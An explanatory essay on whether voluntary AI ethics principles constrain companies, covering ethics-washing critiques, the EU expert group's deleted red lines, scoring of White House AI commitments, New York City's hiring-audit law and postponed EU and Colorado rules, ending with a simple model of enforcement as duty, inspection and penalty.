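Google was able to delete its weapons pledge in 2025 because no court or regulator could enforce it. Lawyers call such commitments soft law. Critics had by then argued for years that companies liked AI principles for this reason. They accused companies of ethics washing, or using talk of ethics to look responsible or to put off regulation. Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, called ethics an "escape from regulation" in the title of a 2018 essay. Van Maanen (2022) writes in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that ethics also lets companies choose the principles that restrict them least.

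Munn (2022) goes furthest in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling AI principles meaningless because people disagree about the key terms, isolated because the industry and the training of its workers largely ignore ethics, and toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them.

Whether a company is washing depends on its motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. The critics also make four claims that are easier to check:

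- Breaking a principle costs a company nothing.
- Principles are too vague for anyone to break.
- They leave out the most important questions, such as whether a system should exist.
- Publishing them delays binding law.

### Penalties for a broken promise

Munn cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who wrote that there are "no tangible penalties" for violating principles. The documents themselves impose none, but a company that ignores a promise it has published can violate American consumer law, which bans deceptive business practices.

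In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case on these grounds against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. The company had told users that it would not use face recognition on their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for many users. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

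Because this remedy punishes companies for promises that turn out to be false, it perversely favors vague ones, like the text that replaced Google's weapons pledge. A company can also openly withdraw a promise without deceiving anyone.

Other laws apply whatever a company has promised. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) concluded that existing discrimination and data-protection law could do much against biased software if governments enforced it. One of his examples predates AI principles by decades. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a computer program to sort applicants. The program copied earlier decisions by staff, so it marked down women and people from immigrant families. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination.

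However, discrimination law mostly protects listed characteristics such as race and sex. If an insurer's software charges more to people who shop online after midnight, and those people are no more likely to belong to any protected group, most of these laws do not apply. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought new rules were probably necessary, and that each sector should have its own because a single set could not fit every use of AI.

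### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Medicine also relies on broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy, and few people call medical ethics useless. In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt named four things that help principles work in medicine and that AI development lacks.

| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Restoring and keeping the patient's health | Whatever the market demands |
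| Tradition | Long-standing codes, from the Hippocratic oath to the Declaration of Helsinki | A short history with few settled norms |
| Methods | Tested ways of turning principles into everyday practice | Few proven ways of doing so |
| Accountability | Doctors can lose their licence | Developers need no licence, and professional societies cannot stop them from working |

The lack of a shared aim may be the hardest problem to fix. A doctor works for the patient, but courts buy risk scores such as COMPAS to assess defendants, who have no say in the purchase.

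Interviews with developers support the point about methods. Corrêa and colleagues describe a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups, chosen because the researchers expected health companies to take ethics more seriously than most. Developers there recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. One account of their responsibilities was "to keep the project on schedule". In another study, which Munn cites, everyone interviewed at five companies agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development work took it into account. Eight companies are a very small sample, but the answers fit what larger interview studies found about deadlines and launches.

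Corrêa and colleagues conclude that both the AI industry and the people who work in it need to be regulated. Mittelstadt's comparison supports some kind of outside accountability, but licensing programmers is only one way to provide it. Regulators can also certify the product, as they do with aircraft, which does not require everyone who worked on it to belong to a profession with its own oath.

### Principles that nobody could break

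Munn's best example of a principle too vague to restrain anybody is one from Montreal, that AI should promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures". A data centre may help people communicate and do business while its emissions harm animals, and the principle gives no guidance on whether to build it. He makes a similar point about sustainability, a word that even oil companies use to describe their own AI projects.

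Defenders of guidelines answer that Munn picked vague examples. Some guidelines expand a few broad principles into dozens of requirements that an outsider could check, such as a written record of who is responsible for privacy at each stage of a project. Defenders also argue that some vagueness in the broad principles is unavoidable. The COMPAS theorems show that a risk score usually cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, so a document cannot reasonably require them all. It can require developers to choose a definition, explain the choice and publish the results. Under such a rule, Northpointe would have had to state its definition before ProPublica tested a different one.

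This reply counters the claim that principles must be vague, but it is a weaker defense of the documents that companies published, most of which did not go into such detail. Munn's own remedies include more work on accuracy and auditing, which the ACM and the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms* had already recommended. It was still unclear whether anyone would follow these recommendations.

Van Maanen thinks the trouble comes from starting with principles at all. He cites two philosophers, Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American commission about research on human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds and expected to disagree. They usually agreed about what to do in a particular case, and disagreed only when they tried to explain which principles justified it. With AI guidelines the pattern is reversed, because people widely agree on words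 such as transparency but much less on what a bank should tell a rejected applicant. If the commission's experience is typical, a collection of decided cases would guide developers better than another list of principles. Courts produce such collections, and a company's ethics committee could too if it published its decisions.

### A fair, accountable and transparent way to kill people

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) use satire to argue against narrow principles. They pose as researchers advising an invented company that turns elderly people into food. Software finds people with few social contacts, then uses photographs to pick out those who appear to be over 60. Drones collect them for processing. The public dislikes the plan, so the company asks for help making it ethical, and the researchers apply fairness, accountability and transparency, the three standards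 that gave the FAT* conference its name.

1. **Fairness.** An audit finds that the software selects 44.6% of white men but far smaller shares of most other groups. The company adds data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all groups then lie between 41% and 57%.
2. **Accountability.** The drone gives each person ten seconds to object and put their case to a customer-service operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If they win, the company supplies another elderly person at a discount.
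3. **Transparency.** The drone lists every variable that the software considered and the person's score on each. Members of the public can try the model on a website.

The company makes its software fairer by killing more people. It kills white men at the same rate as before and raises the rate for everyone else to match. On a measure that only compares groups, this is an improvement, as it would be if a bank equalised its refusal rates by turning down more white applicants.

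Keyes and colleagues then partly drop the satire to raise the obvious objection that their method leaves out the question of whether killing the elderly is wrong "in principle". They are right that a developer could work through a checklist on fairness, accountability and transparency without having to consider that question. The *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which the satire cites, do not include it.

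The satire relies on a thin reading of the three words. Most supporters of accountability take it to include putting harm right, which the company admits it cannot do for the dead. UNESCO's recommendation is also broader, requiring organisations to justify using AI at all, which the invented company could not do. The criticism therefore applies more to fairness audits and technical checklists than to principles in general. It also applies to laws that require only an audit.

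### The EU expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which gave them a chance to say which uses of AI were unacceptable. The Commission published the guidelines in April 2019. For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed several of the experts about how the guidelines were written.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the clothing retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed to remove the phrase. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers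 to tensions that developers should weigh and document.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, gave a similar account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had made sure the phrase disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats, consumer and civil-rights organisations held ten, and ethics specialists held four. Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their accounts may be biased, but they agree with each other and with the published text.

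Objections to another passage came from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes too intelligent to control. He thought such scenarios very unlikely but not safe to ignore. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The section was reduced to a footnote recording that some members took these risks seriously and that many others considered them unrealistic. The dispute followed the divide between safety and ethics researchers.

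In extracts from his commentary published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta agreed that the document was unusually concrete. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive impact on their lives. Another member of the group, Sabine Köszegi, said, though, that its work had mainly shown how much more research was needed on explanations.

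Metzinger used ethical argument to conclude that Europe needed binding rules. His case illustrates the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's 2020 warning that critics should not reject ethics as a whole because companies misuse the word. Van Maanen accepts the distinction but replies that ethics has been remarkably ineffective against the misuse. In Brussels, ethical argument was enough to identify the red lines but not to keep them in the text.

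### Whether ethics delays law

Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official whom Munn cites, thought that companies gained from every month that politicians spent discussing ethics. There is some direct evidence that work on ethics delayed work on regulation. The expert group was supposed to advise on regulation as well as write ethics guidelines, but in November 2018 it interrupted the regulatory work because it feared finishing the guidelines late.

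The interruption delayed the work by only months. The group delivered its advice in June 2019, the Commission's deadline, and the Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in 2024. Its recital 27 lists the seven requirements from the 2019 guidelines: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Recitals are not binding, and this one describes the seven as non-binding principles. But the Act's binding articles on high-risk systems, for which the guidelines served as a first draft, cover many of the same subjects, including data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

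Several of the deleted passages also came back.

| Missing from the 2019 guidelines, or cut to a footnote | What the EU AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Ban on research into autonomous weapons | Does not cover military uses |
| Ban on scoring citizens | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Ban on automatic identification by face | Bans police from doing it live in public places, with exceptions |
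| Ban on AI that hides what it is | Requires companies to make clear, in most cases, that people are dealing with AI |
| Long-term risks from very capable AI | Requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks |

Lobbyists removed the red lines from the voluntary guidelines, but the law still included them. Whether the guidelines sped up the law is less clear, since the Commission might have regulated these subjects anyway.

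In the United States, principles multiplied and Congress passed no general AI law, which looks more like the delay that critics describe. But Congress had also failed to pass the consumer privacy bill of rights that the White House recommended in 2014, before AI principles became common. As examples, Munn describes how Uber and Airbnb expanded faster than governments could regulate them, but neither company needed a statement of AI ethics to do so. Companies have several ways to slow legislation, and publishing ethics principles is probably one of the less important.

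### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. They were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

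Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how fully the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording, and made 480 decisions based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

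Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on the three items, which is about 8 of the 48 possible points across 16 companies. Eleven companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned about 8 of their possible 15 points.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised any disclosure, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies broke about half of their promises. A company might guard its models well but not publish its defences because doing so could help thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those already in use, so a company with no such model could argue that it had nothing to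 do.

The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so some of the actions may have come before the commitments. The six top scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI. They had more reason than the others to test their models and publish the results, whether or not the White House asked them to.

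The study's clearest finding is that the White House assigned nobody to check the commitments and did not ask the companies to report back. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory should publish a report six months later on what it did for each commitment, and which of those actions it would not otherwise have taken. Claims about what a company would not otherwise have done would be hard to verify, but an account of what it did would have replaced most of the researchers' search through hundreds of documents.

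### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City went further and required audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has banned employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, as Mayuga (2025), then head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the City Council. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and disclose to applicants that the software is in use. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

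The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7, which is below the regulators' 80% rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but does not forbid it to keep using the software.

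*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked the results and emailed the employers, they confirmed 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

Some of those 95% of employers may not have broken the law. An employer that doesn't use hiring software has nothing to publish, and one that does may send its notices by email. The city's definition also covers software only if the employer relies entirely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same program, and one gives its score a weight of 60% while the other gives it 40% and an interview 60%, only the first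 needs an audit. The study's title is its term for the resulting situation, in which outsiders cannot see the weights and so cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

The employers' replies suggest that many used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped, or never started, using it for jobs in New York. That is a change in conduct, though not the one lawmakers mainly wanted.

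Employers are more likely to publish good audit results than bad ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help applicants win a discrimination case worth far more than the fines for hiding it. At $1,500 a day, those fines come to at most $547,500 a year per report if the city counts each unpublished report as a single violation. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow, and most of the missing ratios concerned indigenous groups.

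The rules also gave auditors a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some of its past data as long as it discloses this.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff telephoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The city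 relied on complaints to decide where to look, so the misdirected calls made problems harder for it to find.

The 17 are potential breaches that no court has confirmed, and several may concern one company. Even so, the comptroller compared two inspections of the same documents and showed that the city's had missed nearly all of these potential breaches. The students could not establish this, because they had no way to tell whether a missing report meant that no software was in use.

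The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research division. The agency's priorities include algorithmic decisions. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued Everalbum.

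The 53% score for the White House commitments and New York's 5% have different denominators, so they don't show that voluntary promises work better than the law. Wang and colleagues knew that all 16 companies had made the commitments and gave them credit for anything relevant they had published, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the New York law covers.

### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

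The EU AI Act has larger penalties. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. These powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge what they have changed.

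The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems, such as software for recruitment, credit and criminal justice, caused most of the alarm in the 2010s. The duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So eight years after the expert group published its guidelines, a European applicant rejected by biased hiring software will still rely mainly on older discrimination and data-protection law.

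Colorado changed its law even more. In 2024 the state passed an act to protect people from discrimination by algorithms, with duties for companies that develop AI systems as well as those that use them. The act never took effect, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates its repeal and replacement to 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower and expects it to apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as new Californian rules on automated decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the revision as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier act in April and that enforcement is suspended.

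In October 2026 Colorado's attorney general, who will enforce the law, published draft rules and said that his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this was not enough. It asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or a written policy, because an informal assurance does not bind the attorney general later. Critics of soft law make the same complaint, but here the unenforceable promise was the government's.

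The Chamber also wanted to narrow a presumption about when software has "materially influenced" a decision. That detail may matter more than the starting date, because New York's experience suggests that many companies will decide the law doesn't cover their software if the choice is left to them.

### Duty, inspection and penalty

A rule gives a company a financial reason to change its conduct only if three things hold at once: the company has a clear duty, somebody is likely to notice a breach, and the breach then costs something. As a rough model,

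expected cost of a breach = chance that the duty applies × chance that an inspector finds the breach × penalty.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so even a large fine amounts to little if the inspector finds almost no breaches. Suppose that all 17 potential problems in New York were real breaches, and that the city would have fined the one it found. An employer with a faulty audit then had a 1 in 17 chance of a $1,500 daily fine, or an expected fine of about $88 a day. Doubling the fine would raise that to about $176, while finding every breach would raise it to $1,500 without any change in the law.

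Earlier cases fit this pattern. The Robodebt scheme was unlawful from the start, so the duty existed, but hundreds of thousands of people received false debts before a test case forced the government to concede. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the order was clear and the regulator was watching. The company stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fines are not always necessary. The Royal Free hospital was not fined for unlawfully transferring patient records, but the regulator knew what had happened and could order the trust to correct it.

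These cases are well known, not a representative sample, and money is not the only reason companies obey rules. The model also leaves out whether a law requires the right thing. An employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 by publishing an audit each year that shows its software rejecting women. Since January 2026, Illinois has both required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and banned them from using it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Discrimination is harder to prove in court than a failure to publish an audit, but banning it gives employers a reason to fix the software.

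The New York law also doesn't let job seekers sue. A rejected applicant can only complain to the city, and the call may not reach the right office. European law gave the Austrian customer her own right to know why a phone company had turned her down, so she didn't have to wait for an inspector to act. Her case changed what companies across the EU must explain.
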